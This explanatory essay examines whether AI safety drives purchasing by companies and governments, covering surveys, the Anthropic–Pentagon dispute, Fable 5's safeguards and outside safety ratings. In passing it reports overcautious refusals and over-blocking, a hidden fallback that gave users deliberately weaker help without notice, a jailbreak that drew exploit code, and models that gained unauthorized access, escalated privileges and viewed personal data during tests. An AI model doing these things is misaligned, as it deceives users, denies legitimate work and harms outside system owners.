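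Other surveys find a lot of concern but don't show that it affects which supplier companies choose. KPMG's *AI Quarterly Q2 2026 Pulse Survey* (2026) covered 204 leaders of US organizations with annual revenue of at least $1 billion, between April 28 and May 25. Of these leaders, 92% expected data security, privacy and risk to influence their AI strategy over the next six months, compared with 68% for access to cheaper models. Such concern could lead a company to pick a safer supplier or to postpone buying from anyone.

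The research firm Info-Tech (2026) drew a stronger conclusion than its data support. It surveyed 258 people in 2025 and announced that none thought AI safeguards impaired innovation. Nobody chose the answer "We see no need for these principles, as they impair our innovation initiatives", but a manager who wanted safeguards and found that they slowed the work would not have chosen it either.

Investors' surveys cover switching more directly, but the investors have money at stake. Willison (2024) quotes a Menlo Ventures report on why organizations move to a new model. "Security and safety considerations" came first at 46%, followed by price at 44%, performance at 42% and expanded capabilities at 41%. These percentages are too close for their order to mean much, and the top answer combines protection from hackers with every other kind of safety. By mid-2025 Menlo had concluded that performance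 drives these decisions.

The investors disagree about which lab is ahead, and each gives the largest share to the lab it invests in. Tully and colleagues at Menlo estimated in December 2025 that Anthropic received 40% of company spending on language models and OpenAI 27%. A month later, Wang and colleagues at Andreessen Horowitz put OpenAI's share at about 56%. Different samples may explain much of the gap, since Menlo included startups and Andreessen Horowitz surveyed only large companies.

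Andreessen Horowitz reported that Anthropic had gained more ground than any other frontier lab since May 2025. This finding deserves more weight because it goes against the firm's interest as an investor. Executives attributed Anthropic's success in software development and data analysis to rapid gains in capability. They did not mention safety, even though Anthropic is the lab best known for it.

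### AI agents inside company systems

IDC (2026), a market research firm, argues that trust matters more with agents because they act across systems. That should make buyers place more value on resistance to prompt injection and on agents staying within the limits of their assigned task.

Sellers talk as though safety now matters to buyers. Kelly reports that it was the main topic on the opening day of Dreamforce, a business-software conference, in September 2026. By then, agents from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had been involved in a series of security incidents, some of which affected other companies. But the people on stage were selling AI, and it is hard to find a corporate buyer who publicly says it chose a model because it resisted prompt injection or stayed within scope. Some may have done so without saying so, since a company has good reason not to advertise which attacks it fears.

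Many companies seem to rely on their own checks of agents instead. In KPMG's survey, 53% of organizations had deployed agents. The most common plan for limiting the risk, at 52%, was to have a person validate an agent's output without overseeing each action. That would catch a wrong answer but could miss a correct one that the agent reached by going out of scope, as the models did in the Hugging Face incident. A company that checks only results would benefit from a model that stays within scope, but might never find out which of two models does so.

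Companies can also restrict an agent from the outside, with testable controls like those in OpenAI's September sales post. Suppliers that offer such restrictions would have an advantage under the Cloud Security Alliance's control on agents. As a result, suppliers may compete more on software that restricts a model and less on the model's own alignment.

Agents also make it harder for a safer rival to win an existing customer. Wang and colleagues found that companies had become more reluctant to switch models after building instructions and guardrails around a particular one. "Quality assurance of agents is not super easy," one executive told them, and changing models could take a lot of engineering time. A customer's own safety work therefore helps its current supplier keep the business. A model that better resists prompt injection has a better chance of winning a new project, where the buyer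 has to do that work whichever model it chooses.

Companies could still come to choose AI models partly for their resistance to prompt injection, because outside testers already measure it. Gray Swan, for example, measures how often attackers succeed when given 15 attempts. A company could set a limit on that rate in its contract. It could also count the rate when scoring bids, which would give labs a reason to reduce it below that limit.

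## Governments as buyers

Governments review AI suppliers much as companies do, but they can also punish a supplier in ways no private customer can. The United States did so in 2026, after Anthropic refused to allow two military uses of Claude. Lawsuits in two courts revealed much of the negotiation, which rarely happens with a corporate purchase.

### Two uses Anthropic would not allow

US defense and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, on terms described in the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Anthropic let the Department of Defense, which now calls itself the Department of War, use Claude more freely than ordinary customers could, including for offensive cyber operations. But it always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which an AI system chooses and attacks targets by itself.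 The department accepted those limits for two years. In that time it gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance, after 18 months of vetting, and an agreement worth up to $200 million over two years.

In fall 2025, the Defense Department and Anthropic began discussing the use of Claude on GenAI.mil, the department's AI platform. The department asked Anthropic to remove every restriction and accept a clause allowing it to use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept two. On January 9, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put a similar clause, allowing "any lawful use", in every contract for AI services.

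Anthropic had a different reason for each limit. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude could not yet carry out autonomous warfare reliably enough, given the harm a mistake could do. On surveillance, he argued mainly that AI makes possible things that existing law was not written to address. A better model might remove the first objection, but it would make the second problem worse.

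The department held that the law already limits what the military may do and that a supplier shouldn't add limits of its own. Emil Michael, the official who led the negotiations, said Anthropic had proposed that officials call the company in real time if they needed an exception. He took this as a demand for a role in approving operations. He also complained that an Anthropic executive had questioned Claude's use in a military operation, though Amodei later told the department that the company had no objection to it. Thayer (2026) makes this argument from outside government in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*. He accepts that a company may decline the government's business, but sees operational uncertainty when a critical supplier "reserves control over lawful military uses of its technology".

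Hegseth met Amodei on February 24 and gave him three days to accept. If Anthropic refused, he would label the company a "supply chain risk", or he might invoke the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the limits. He was threatening to treat Claude either as a danger to national security or as essential. Amodei refused publicly on February 26. The next day President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with the company. The formal designation followed on March 3. A day later, Michael told Amodei in an email about a new draft of the contract that he thought they were "very close".

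### What OpenAI agreed to

OpenAI announced its own agreement with the department within hours of the break with Anthropic. It accepted use for all lawful purposes but said it also ruled out mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons and high-stakes automated decisions. OpenAI's published weapons clause applied where law, regulation or department policy already required human control. After criticism, OpenAI added wording against the intentional surveillance of Americans.

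OpenAI also described technical safeguards, saying it would provide its models only through the cloud, run its own safety software and keep employees with security clearances involved. Goldman reported that Amodei called OpenAI's messaging "safety theater" in a memo to employees.

OpenAI says it kept more technical control over its models than Anthropic had over Claude Gov, the version of Claude for national security work. Anthropic could not see the department's requests or change a model once the department had it. The department objected to a supplier deciding which lawful uses were acceptable, but OpenAI's account suggests it did not object to a supplier's technical safeguards as such.

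### Why the department saw a defect

A limit on use is a promise by the customer, whereas a safety property is how the model behaves regardless of that promise. Anthropic protects the commercial version of Claude by training the model to behave in certain ways, running software that can detect and sometimes block harmful activity, and making customers agree to a usage policy. For the department, the software could only record risk scores, which Anthropic couldn't see. The two disputed limits were in the usage policy. The federal court for the Northern District of California found them "purely contractual", because Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them.

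The department could therefore have broken the promise without Claude stopping it. Still, the department had some reason to connect the contract to the model's behavior. The D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) notes that Anthropic also trains restrictions into Claude, and that those restrictions had more than once stopped the model from doing tasks for government users. One of those users was the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial model, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem.

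Officials feared that Anthropic would go further and "surreptitiously alter the behavior of the model" in a future version to match its own moral judgments. Alignment is a credence attribute, so the department couldn't fully rule this out by testing. At a hearing in May, Judge Neomi Rao called Claude "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. But every frontier model is a black box, and the government conceded that Claude itself was no riskier than the others. It argued that Anthropic was different because officials didn't trust the company.

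A lab's firm principles can therefore count against it with a buyer that might want something those principles forbid. Claude could not be fully aligned with both its developer and the department, because they intended different things. The limits also mainly protected people outside the contract, such as Americans under surveillance or civilians near a target. The department gave up some freedom and, in its view, got nothing in return that the law didn't already provide.

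### Two courts, two answers

Anthropic sued in two courts because the department had relied on two statutes. In California, Judge Rita Lin temporarily blocked the government's measures on March 26 and ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims on August 27. She found that the government had punished the company for publicly criticizing it, and that the department remained free to choose another supplier. She also found that the department's explanation had shifted. Michael first warned that Anthropic might shut Claude off during an operation, but a week later he discussed only the risk from updated models. The department and its cloud providers test each new model before using it, and the record contained no explanation of why those tests would miss sabotage.

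On September 25 the D.C. Circuit upheld the exclusion by two votes to one. It held that the department had acted because Anthropic refused a contract term, not because of the company's views.

Both courts relied on the period before the dispute, when Anthropic had faced no reprisal. In the passage quoted in Reason's *Anthropic's "Supply Chain Risk" Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026), the appeals court reasoned that Anthropic had already campaigned for AI safety for years, so its speech could not have caused the punishment. Lin pointed out that the usage limits had also been in force for two years, so they alone could not explain it. Then, in early 2026, the department insisted on its new clause and the argument became public at almost the same time, so the timing can't show which of them mattered.

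The statutes also differ. The one before Lin covers the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage or subvert a system, while the one before the appeals court covers "any person" and adds "otherwise manipulate". The majority read "manipulate" as requiring no bad motive, so the question became "*what* Anthropic does, not *why* Anthropic does it". Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that Congress had meant deliberate subversion by deceptive means. *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), from CCIA, a trade association that supported Anthropic in court, warns that a supplier could now become a security risk by openly enforcing its license terms. If so, a lab that sells to the Pentagon has a reason to write fewer limits into its contracts, even limits it would never need to enforce.

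On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expected the court to agree, but it had not decided by November 20. The department could then still keep Claude out of its own supply chain, but Lin had ruled against the wider ban on federal agencies and contractors.

### What purchasing rules reward

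The Pentagon's clause is only one of the rules for selling AI to the US government. In April 2025, the White House's Office of Management and Budget issued two memoranda that apply to most agencies but exclude national security systems. One of them, M-25-21, covers "high-impact" AI, which includes systems whose output is a main basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. Agencies must test such a system before using it, assess its effects, monitor it and provide human oversight. Suppliers can make this work easier by providing good test results and monitoring tools.

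Under M-25-22, which covers purchasing, agencies must protect government data by stopping suppliers from training commercial models on nonpublic data without consent. They must also make it practical to change suppliers later, which protects the government's bargaining power and could help a safer rival replace an existing supplier.

In December 2025, OMB added M-26-04, which requires contracts for language models to include requirements for truthfulness and ideological neutrality. Agencies must also collect documents such as the supplier's acceptable use policy and a model or system card. Truthfulness is a form of reliability, so the truthfulness requirement rewards one kind of safety. The neutrality requirement is riskier for a lab that trains its model on an explicit set of values, because an official might regard some of those values as ideology.

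The General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates contracts that many agencies use, published a draft AI clause in March 2026, soon after the break with Anthropic. The draft would let the government use an AI system for any lawful purpose and would bar the system from refusing a task because of the supplier's discretionary policies. The Pentagon's January rule limits what a lab can put in its contract, but the GSA clause would also cover refusals that a lab trains into the model.

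| US rule | Terms that reward safety | Terms that penalize restrictions |
|---|---|---|
| OMB M-25-21 | Testing, monitoring and human oversight of high-impact AI | None |
| OMB M-25-22 | Protection of government data | None |
| OMB M-26-04 | Truthfulness; disclosure of policies and model documents | Possibly the neutrality term |
| Pentagon instruction, January 2026 | None in the clause itself | "Any lawful use" |
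| GSA draft, March 2026 | Protection of government data | Any lawful purpose; no refusals based on the supplier's policies |

Most of the terms in the middle column are entry requirements, as are security clearances. Claude was authorized for the most sensitive unclassified workloads in June 2025, which allowed Anthropic to compete for them but did not prevent its exclusion nine months later.

The European Commission's model clauses for public buyers are built around a system's intended purpose. A European agency that buys a translation tool under these clauses agrees with the supplier on what the tool is for. An "any lawful use" clause, by contrast, lets the buyer change the purpose without asking the supplier.

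The European clauses are not directly comparable to the Pentagon's approach, though, because they are voluntary and based on the EU's AI Act, which exempts systems used only for military purposes. European defense ministries might want the same freedom as the Pentagon. The GSA draft is a closer comparison because it covers ordinary civilian purchasing, and it does conflict with the European clauses.

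### What the dispute cost Anthropic

The Pentagon agreement was worth at most about $100 million a year, or roughly 0.5% of Anthropic's annualized revenue of $19 billion in early March. Anthropic had far more to lose from contractors. It told the Northern District of California that the full ban would cut revenue from defense contractors and other department-related clients by 50% to 100%, and its total 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars". Anthropic was seeking the court's protection when it made that estimate, so it had a reason to stress the damage. Lin's order in March stopped most of the ban before anyone could measure its effect.

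The losses on record are smaller. One partner with a contract worth millions of dollars a year replaced Claude with a competing model for its non-defense work with the Food and Drug Administration. More than 100 corporate customers told Anthropic they were worried about being associated with it. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* says the department canceled its contracts with the company, but government lawyers later argued in California that Anthropic's federal contracts had not ended. Lin said the contracts had survived because of her injunction.

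The label can also cost Anthropic business that the government never banned. *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk "Designation"* reports that government lawyers told the California court that contractors could still use Claude for work outside the department, and could even use it under a general license to write software for the department's national security systems. But Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors* reports that, after the September ruling, lawyers at Blank Rome suggested that contractors consider whether to drop Anthropic's products entirely. A contractor might do so because removing one supplier is easier than proving which projects used it.

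Anthropic gained publicity and, for a time, many new app users. The government's lawyers pointed out that the company's valuation had risen since the dispute. None of this shows that a corporate customer chose Claude because Anthropic had refused the Pentagon, and the court record contains no figure for such gains.

The government, too, remained interested in Claude. Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on April 7, and ten days later Amodei discussed possible collaboration with senior White House officials. According to news reports from around that time, the National Security Agency, which is part of the Department of Defense, had begun deploying the model.

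## When safeguards cost sales, speed or scores

The Pentagon objected to two limits in a contract, while Anthropic's business customers complained in 2026 about safeguards that interrupted their work or kept copies of their data. Safeguards can have five drawbacks, all of which arose with Claude Fable 5: the model refuses or downgrades harmless requests, customers lose privacy, screening uses computing power, a release comes late, and people spend time on testing and review.

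### Harmless requests sent to a weaker model

Fable 5 runs alongside classifiers that screen for misuse. When one flags a request about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, the less capable Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead and the user gets a notice. The same happens with suspected distillation, which means collecting a model's answers in bulk to train a competing model. Anthropic chose this fallback because it considered an answer from Opus "a far better experience than an outright refusal".

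No classifier perfectly separates dangerous requests from harmless ones, so a lab has to choose between catching more harmless requests and missing more dangerous ones. Anthropic set its classifiers to catch many requests that were probably harmless, a buffer it calls a safety margin. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), this margin was much larger than in any earlier launch. The margin also helps against jailbreaks, because one that gets slightly past the classifier usually reaches only harmless material.

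Fallbacks occurred in fewer than 5% of sessions, according to Anthropic's early data, but they could still affect some users far more than others. For example, if biologists and security researchers accounted for 4% of sessions and triggered a fallback every time, while nobody else ever did, the overall rate would be 4% even though those users never got the full model.

Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) acknowledges that the company launched the model with almost all biology queries blocked, because useful and dangerous biology can look alike. For example, to develop captopril, a drug for high blood pressure, scientists isolated toxic parts of snake venom that make blood pressure crash. Anthropic could have delayed the launch until its classifier drew finer distinctions, but it estimated that this would have taken weeks or months. It therefore launched without waiting,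 which gave programmers and analysts the model sooner but served biologists badly.

In August, Anthropic retrained the classifier, which cut biology fallbacks by about 85% in the company's tests. People asking about symptoms or lab results benefited most. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to a weaker model, by then Opus 5, so Fable 5 remained unusable for professional drug development.

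At first, Anthropic's Fable 5 gave deliberately weaker help to users who asked for help with building frontier AI models. It didn't tell them it was doing this, so customers couldn't be sure whether they had been affected. Anthropic estimated that the safeguard would affect about 0.03% of traffic, from fewer than 0.1% of organizations (quoted in Willison, 2026).

*Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, a critique in the AI newsletter Interconnects, accepted the visible fallbacks as frustrating but consistent. It objected that the hidden fallback misled users and looked like a way to protect Anthropic's lead over other developers. Anthropic replaced the hidden fallback with a visible classifier within two days. The newsletter welcomed the change but said it didn't fully restore trust.

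### Refusing less as a selling point

Labs knew before Fable 5 that customers resent needless refusals. Users of Claude 2.1, released in November 2023, complained that it would not explain how to kill a process, the ordinary term for stopping a running program. When Anthropic launched Claude 3 in March 2024, it advertised the models as significantly less likely to refuse requests that came close to their limits without crossing them. With GPT-5 in August 2025, OpenAI began training models to give as much help as they safely could, instead of choosing between a full answer and a refusal.

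Anthropic loosened Fable's restrictions much faster. The table compares the June 9 launch of Fable 5 with the September 1 launch of Fable 5.1, based on Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* and the company's earlier posts.

| Restriction | June 9 | September 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Biology | Most requests fell back to Opus 4.8 | 85% fewer fallbacks on basic biology and medical questions; research requests went to Opus models |
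| Cybersecurity | Fallback for finding flaws as well as exploiting them | Finding flaws allowed; about 60% fewer interventions per session in Claude Code |
| Building frontier AI | Weaker help, without notice | Visible classifier, since June 11 |
| Business data | Anthropic kept all traffic for 30 days | No retention for eligible customers, until a new system was ready |

These improvements have two sources. The biology classifier became more accurate while keeping much the same level of protection. In cybersecurity, Anthropic also changed the rule to let Fable 5.1 look for vulnerabilities. Both changes reduce interruptions, and customers can't easily tell them apart, but only the rule change gives attackers something that Fable 5 withheld.

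The 60% figure may also overstate the new version's improvement, because Anthropic measured it against "the previous safeguards on Fable 5", which it had made stricter at the end of June.

### Points lost on benchmarks

A safeguard can lower a model's test scores as well as annoy its users. Interconnects warned in June that customers might not get the performance shown in Fable 5's launch table, because some of their prompts would go to Opus 4.8. In September Anthropic tested Fable 5.1 with the same safeguards customers get, and acknowledged that this probably lowered its scores.

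Scores on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a coding benchmark, give a rough idea of how much safeguards can lower performance. Mythos 5.1 scored 60.9%, and Fable 5.1, the same model with stricter safeguards, scored 55.8%. Some of that 5.1-point gap may be due to chance, but it is larger than Fable 5.1's 3.5-point lead over Opus 5.

On AutomationBench, a test of business workflows, Fable 5 got zero on every task that its safeguards interrupted and scored 17.1% overall. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 19.6%. Anthropic did not say how many tasks were interrupted, so it is unclear whether Fable 5 would have outscored Sol without the interruptions.

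Rivals then use such scores in their advertising. The Free Press Journal reports that when OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra, it claimed 64.6% on a test of scientific work, against 52.6% for Fable 5.1. The lower score matches the one Anthropic had published two days earlier, measured with safeguards on and biology tasks passed to Opus 5. The comparison is fair for an ordinary buyer, who would get those safeguards too, but less fair as a comparison of the underlying models. A lab that wants to win such comparisons has a reason to screen fewer requests.

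### Why Fable 5 was unavailable for 19 days

Three days after the launch, the US government ordered Anthropic to keep Fable 5 and Mythos 5 from all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees. *Fable's Return and Fallout* attributes the order to the Department of Commerce, which used its power over exports. Anthropic had no reliable way to check every user's nationality, so it shut both models off for everyone on June 12. It restored Fable 5 on July 1.

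The US government issued a directive to suspend access to Fable 5 because officials thought its safeguards had failed. Amazon researchers had prompted the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic responded that weaker models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could do both. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, Anthropic argued that applying this standard to every lab would essentially halt new releases.

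Anthropic had an obvious interest in playing down the finding. But others can easily check its claim about weaker models, and the government lifted the controls without requiring it to withdraw the model permanently. The company also reported that researchers at the Commerce Department's AI testing center considered both the old and the new safeguards extraordinarily strong.

Anthropic replaced Fable 5 with Fable 5.1 after 84 days. For 19 of those days, nobody could use Fable 5, while GPT-5.5 stayed on sale. To get Fable 5 back on sale, Anthropic trained a classifier that blocked Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases but flagged more of customers' harmless requests during routine coding and debugging.

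### Thirty days of customer data

An attacker can split a job across many sessions and accounts so that each request looks harmless. Software that checks each request separately and then discards it would miss the pattern. Anthropic therefore decided to keep all business traffic on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for 30 days. It promised not to train models on the data, to log every time an employee looked at it, and to delete it afterward in almost all cases.

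The rule affected organizations with zero data retention, but not individuals, whose conversations Anthropic already stored. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security* pointed out that the rule overrode agreements companies had already negotiated, with no way to opt out. To keep the old terms, a company had to use a weaker Claude model or go to another lab.

Anthropic had expected some resistance to its data retention rule, saying in its June statement on the suspension that the rule "carries real costs for us with customers". CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* reports that banks, healthcare providers and law firms had been unable to adopt the models. Such buyers required zero data retention.

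Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes how the company worked out an alternative with more than 100 customers, including the largest US banks. Most understood the case for monitoring but objected to Anthropic holding the data. Adding another company that stores client information means notifying every client and updating contracts. Many customers also work under rules about who may read privileged legal documents or drug-safety reports, so they wanted their own staff to review anything suspicious. They also worried about whether Anthropic's automated monitoring would meet their regulators' standards.

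Anthropic announced Enterprise Frontier Safeguards on September 1. With it, the customer can store the data in its own cloud account, encrypted with its own keys. Anthropic's software scans recent traffic for signs of serious misuse or stolen passwords and sends any alert to the customer, without an Anthropic employee needing to read the material.

This keeps most of the monitoring but leaves the customer to judge the alerts. That should work well when someone has stolen an employee's password, because the customer wants to catch the thief. It protects outsiders less if the customer ignores an alert or benefits from the misuse.

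Anthropic also gave up some protection until the new system was ready. It let eligible customers use Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 with zero data retention, although it had argued that checking each request separately was not enough to catch the most sophisticated misuse. The company evidently thought the extra risk from these customers was small compared with the business it might lose.

PYMNTS's *Anthropic Revises Enterprise Data Retention Policy After Customer Pushback* notes that Anthropic gets most of its revenue from businesses and was preparing to sell shares. The June rule still applied to subscribers outside the enterprise program. The Stack reports that OpenAI had introduced a similar policy a month earlier, so Anthropic was also catching up with a rival.

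One customer said the new safeguards would let it use AI in "parts of the business that we wouldn't have been able to before". Anthropic chose the testimonial, but it fits the complaints from regulated firms. These customers wanted privacy, and they accepted monitoring for misuse once they no longer had to give up privacy for it.

### Computing power and staff time

Classifiers use computing power on every request they screen, harmless or not. Anthropic reported in early 2025 that an earlier version of its classifiers added 23.7% to the computing needed to run a model. A year later it said that a redesign had cut this to about 1%. Fable 5's classifiers cover more subjects, so they may add a different amount. The lab pays for this computing, but if it recovers the money through token prices, customers who never ask about biology help pay for screening those who do.

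Anthropic charges nothing for Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, but customers who store the data themselves pay their cloud provider for storing and moving it. They also have to staff the alert queue, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud*. Unlike a large bank, which already has a team for this kind of work, a smaller firm may have to hire one.

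Inside the lab, safeguards mainly take employees away from other work. In the month before Fable 5's launch, Anthropic moved people from other teams to double the number of researchers and engineers working on its safeguards. After the suspension, it promised to monitor the main channels for jailbreak reports around the clock and to dedicate teams and computing power to joint research with the government.

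### How long a lab will wait

Interconnects estimated, using a method it called imperfect, that Anthropic released Fable 5 more than two months after finishing its training. By that estimate, the wait was almost as long as the 84 days Fable 5 was out before Fable 5.1 replaced it. Delay costs a lab sales when models go out of date this quickly, and a company that builds its agents on a rival's model in the meantime may be slow to switch back.

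Axios reports that OpenAI also slowed the release of GPT-6 Astra to add safety testing, after determining that the model might reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity. At that level, a model can potentially find and exploit unknown flaws across well-protected systems without step-by-step human guidance. The Free Press Journal attributes the delay to the Hugging Face incident, a break-in by OpenAI's own models. The two explanations are compatible, since the break-in would have made the test results harder to dismiss.

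That delay hurt OpenAI most, because customers waiting for Astra could already buy Fable 5. It mainly benefited the owners of computers that Astra might have helped someone attack.

Both labs' safety policies limit such sacrifices. In the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI said it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system "without comparable safeguards". It reasoned that holding back protects people less once an equally dangerous system is available. OpenAI said it would adjust them only if it first confirmed that the risks had changed, announced the adjustment publicly, judged that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and stayed more protective than the other developer.

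Anthropic's revised Responsible Scaling Policy commits the company to hold back a dangerous model only while it believes it has a "significant lead". Anthropic could therefore stop waiting once a competitor caught up, even if that competitor's safeguards were excellent. OpenAI's clause applies only when a competitor's safeguards are worse, but it lets the least careful lab affect what OpenAI requires of itself.

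Each clause has some justification besides sales. If a rival already offers attackers the same help, a lab that keeps its own model off the market loses customers and protects few people. But the lab itself decides whether its rival's model is comparable or its own lead has gone, and it does so when it has the most to lose by waiting. A promise to pause also becomes more expensive as a company grows. Tech Trenches' *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford*, a critical blog post, notes that Anthropic made its original commitment when it was worth $4 billion and dropped it at $380 billion. The post does not claim that the valuation caused the change, and the timing alone can't show that it did.

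### What Anthropic told its investors

Anthropic had to describe these tensions to investors in its share prospectus, published on October 26. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, counts 69,800 words of risk factors, compared with 15,600 in Meta's equivalent filing. Anthropic says in the prospectus that its success depends largely on developing the best frontier models, and admits that their capabilities may therefore "advance more rapidly than our ability to develop, validate, and implement" the matching safety measures.

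The prospectus also lists Anthropic's safety position as a business risk in its own right. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety*, quotes a warning that this position could bring "heightened scrutiny, political backlash, or disproportionate regulatory action". Nolan reports that the company thinks the Pentagon dispute could cause "significant reputational harm" however the lawsuits end. Customers might delay purchases, buy nothing or demand extra protection in their contracts. According to Mowshowitz, the filing also mentions Fable 5's retention rule.

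A reputation for safety is also easy to damage. According to Mills, Anthropic disclosed that four of its models gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems during cybersecurity tests. In one incident, a model used a password it had found to become an administrator, changed settings and viewed someone's personal information. Anthropic found no evidence that the models had pursued goals beyond their assigned tasks, but the owners of those systems had not agreed to take part in the tests.

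Mowshowitz thinks the prospectus understates how much Anthropic is willing to sacrifice for safety. If he is right, the company expected investors to dislike that willingness. Its legal structure still allows it to make such sacrifices. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so it must balance shareholders' financial interests with the interests of people its conduct affects and with its stated purpose of developing AI responsibly. A trust whose members have no financial stake can elect a majority of the directors, and the founders hold 50.1% of the votes on most shareholder matters. Outside investors therefore can't vote to remove an expensive safeguard, or to keep one that the founders want to drop.

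## Who checks a safety claim, and what a false one costs

Investors who bought Anthropic's shares can sue if the prospectus misled them. Customers who read that a model is safe have less protection, because they can't inspect the lab and may never learn if a claim is false. Some outsiders can check for them: organizations that publish ratings, evaluators whom a lab lets inside, and officials who can demand documents and go to court.

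| Check | What the checker sees | Who pays | Who controls publication | What follows from a bad result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published rating | Public documents, plus answers the lab volunteers | The rater | The rater | Bad publicity |
| Evaluator with inside access | Internal data, tools and staff | Donors or the lab | The evaluator, subject to the lab's redactions | Public criticism; the lab decides what to change |
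| Court or regulator | Whatever the law can force the lab to hand over | Taxpayers, or the people suing | The court or agency | Penalties, damages or orders to change |

### Grades for companies

The best-known rating is the *AI Safety Index* (2026) from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from technology. For the summer edition, the institute gathered evidence on nine companies until June 3, using public documents and a survey that five of them answered. It sorted the evidence under 37 indicators in six domains. Seven AI researchers and governance experts then graded the companies in each domain, deciding for themselves how much weight to give each indicator. The institute publishes the average of their grades and keeps the individual grades confidential.

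| Company | Overall grade | Score (maximum 4.3) | Current harms | Existential safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 2.66 | B- | D+ |
| OpenAI | C | 2.28 | C | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | 2.01 | C | D |
| Meta | D+ | 1.32 | D- | F |
| Z.ai | D- | 0.88 | C- | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | 0.87 | C- | F |
| xAI | F | 0.65 | F | F |
| DeepSeek | F | 0.47 | D- | F |
| Mistral | F | 0.33 | F | F |

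The broad ranking is probably more reliable than the letter grades. OpenAI dropped from C+ to C, but its score is only 0.02 below the 2.3 needed for a C+. If all seven reviewers graded every domain, one reviewer grading OpenAI a single step higher throughout (C+ instead of C, for example) would have added about 0.04 to its score, enough to keep the C+. The same change would have raised Anthropic to a B-.

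The institute is also not a neutral examiner. One of its 37 indicators is whether a company answered the institute's survey, and another is whether it endorsed an October 2025 statement on superintelligence that the institute organized. A lab that disagrees with the statement loses credit regardless of its safety practices. Still, these two indicators can't explain the gap between Anthropic and Mistral.

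The bigger problem for a buyer is that the index grades companies, while a crash-test rating grades a particular car. Only four of the indicators are benchmark scores for models, and the rest cover things like whistleblowing policies, safety frameworks and positions on regulation. The evidence also predates Claude Fable 5, GPT-6 Astra and the Hugging Face break-in, so it was little help to anyone choosing a model in November.

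No public evidence shows that a grade has won or lost a sale. The three labs with the highest grades also sell heavily to businesses, but they have the strongest models and the most money for testing, which would explain both their sales and their grades. Better evidence would be a tender that sets a minimum grade, or customers who leave after a downgrade. The index may influence the labs more than their customers. Meta rose from sixth place to fourth after publishing a fuller safety framework, but the institute notes that American and European compliance deadlines were approaching, and those are at least as likely to have prompted the framework.

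### Evaluators inside the lab

Raters who rely on public documents can't see what a lab leaves out. On October 15, 2026, Anthropic said it had begun giving "employee-like access" to a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says the company can't publish everything relevant to safety because some of it would help attackers or competitors. Outsiders can instead examine the material and publish their conclusions.

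*Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian news report, describes the access Anthropic gives six METR researchers. They have company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk teams. Anthropic can't veto what they publish, but it can require redactions in narrow categories agreed in advance, such as customer data, privileged legal material and details of model architecture. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, as long as it doesn't reveal the redacted content. Donations fund METR, though labs also give it access to their models and tokens to run them.

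Three weeks later METR published two assessments of Anthropic, which show how much the redactions matter. The first, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), covers how much AI is speeding up the company's own research. METR could share its broadest conclusions about risk freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it did so to remove information "that could accelerate other AI developers". METR says Anthropic had the right to redact "any non-public information", which is much broader than the categories in the October terms. Either this assessment ran under a different agreement or those categories are broad in practice.

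Anthropic's reason is plausible, since rivals would want evidence about what speeds up AI research. But readers who can't see the evidence have to trust METR's judgment instead of Anthropic's. METR reduces this problem by listing which important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Redactions mattered less in an earlier pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, which looked at the danger of AI agents going rogue inside the labs. According to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), the companies withheld nothing important to its conclusions beyond what the report notes.

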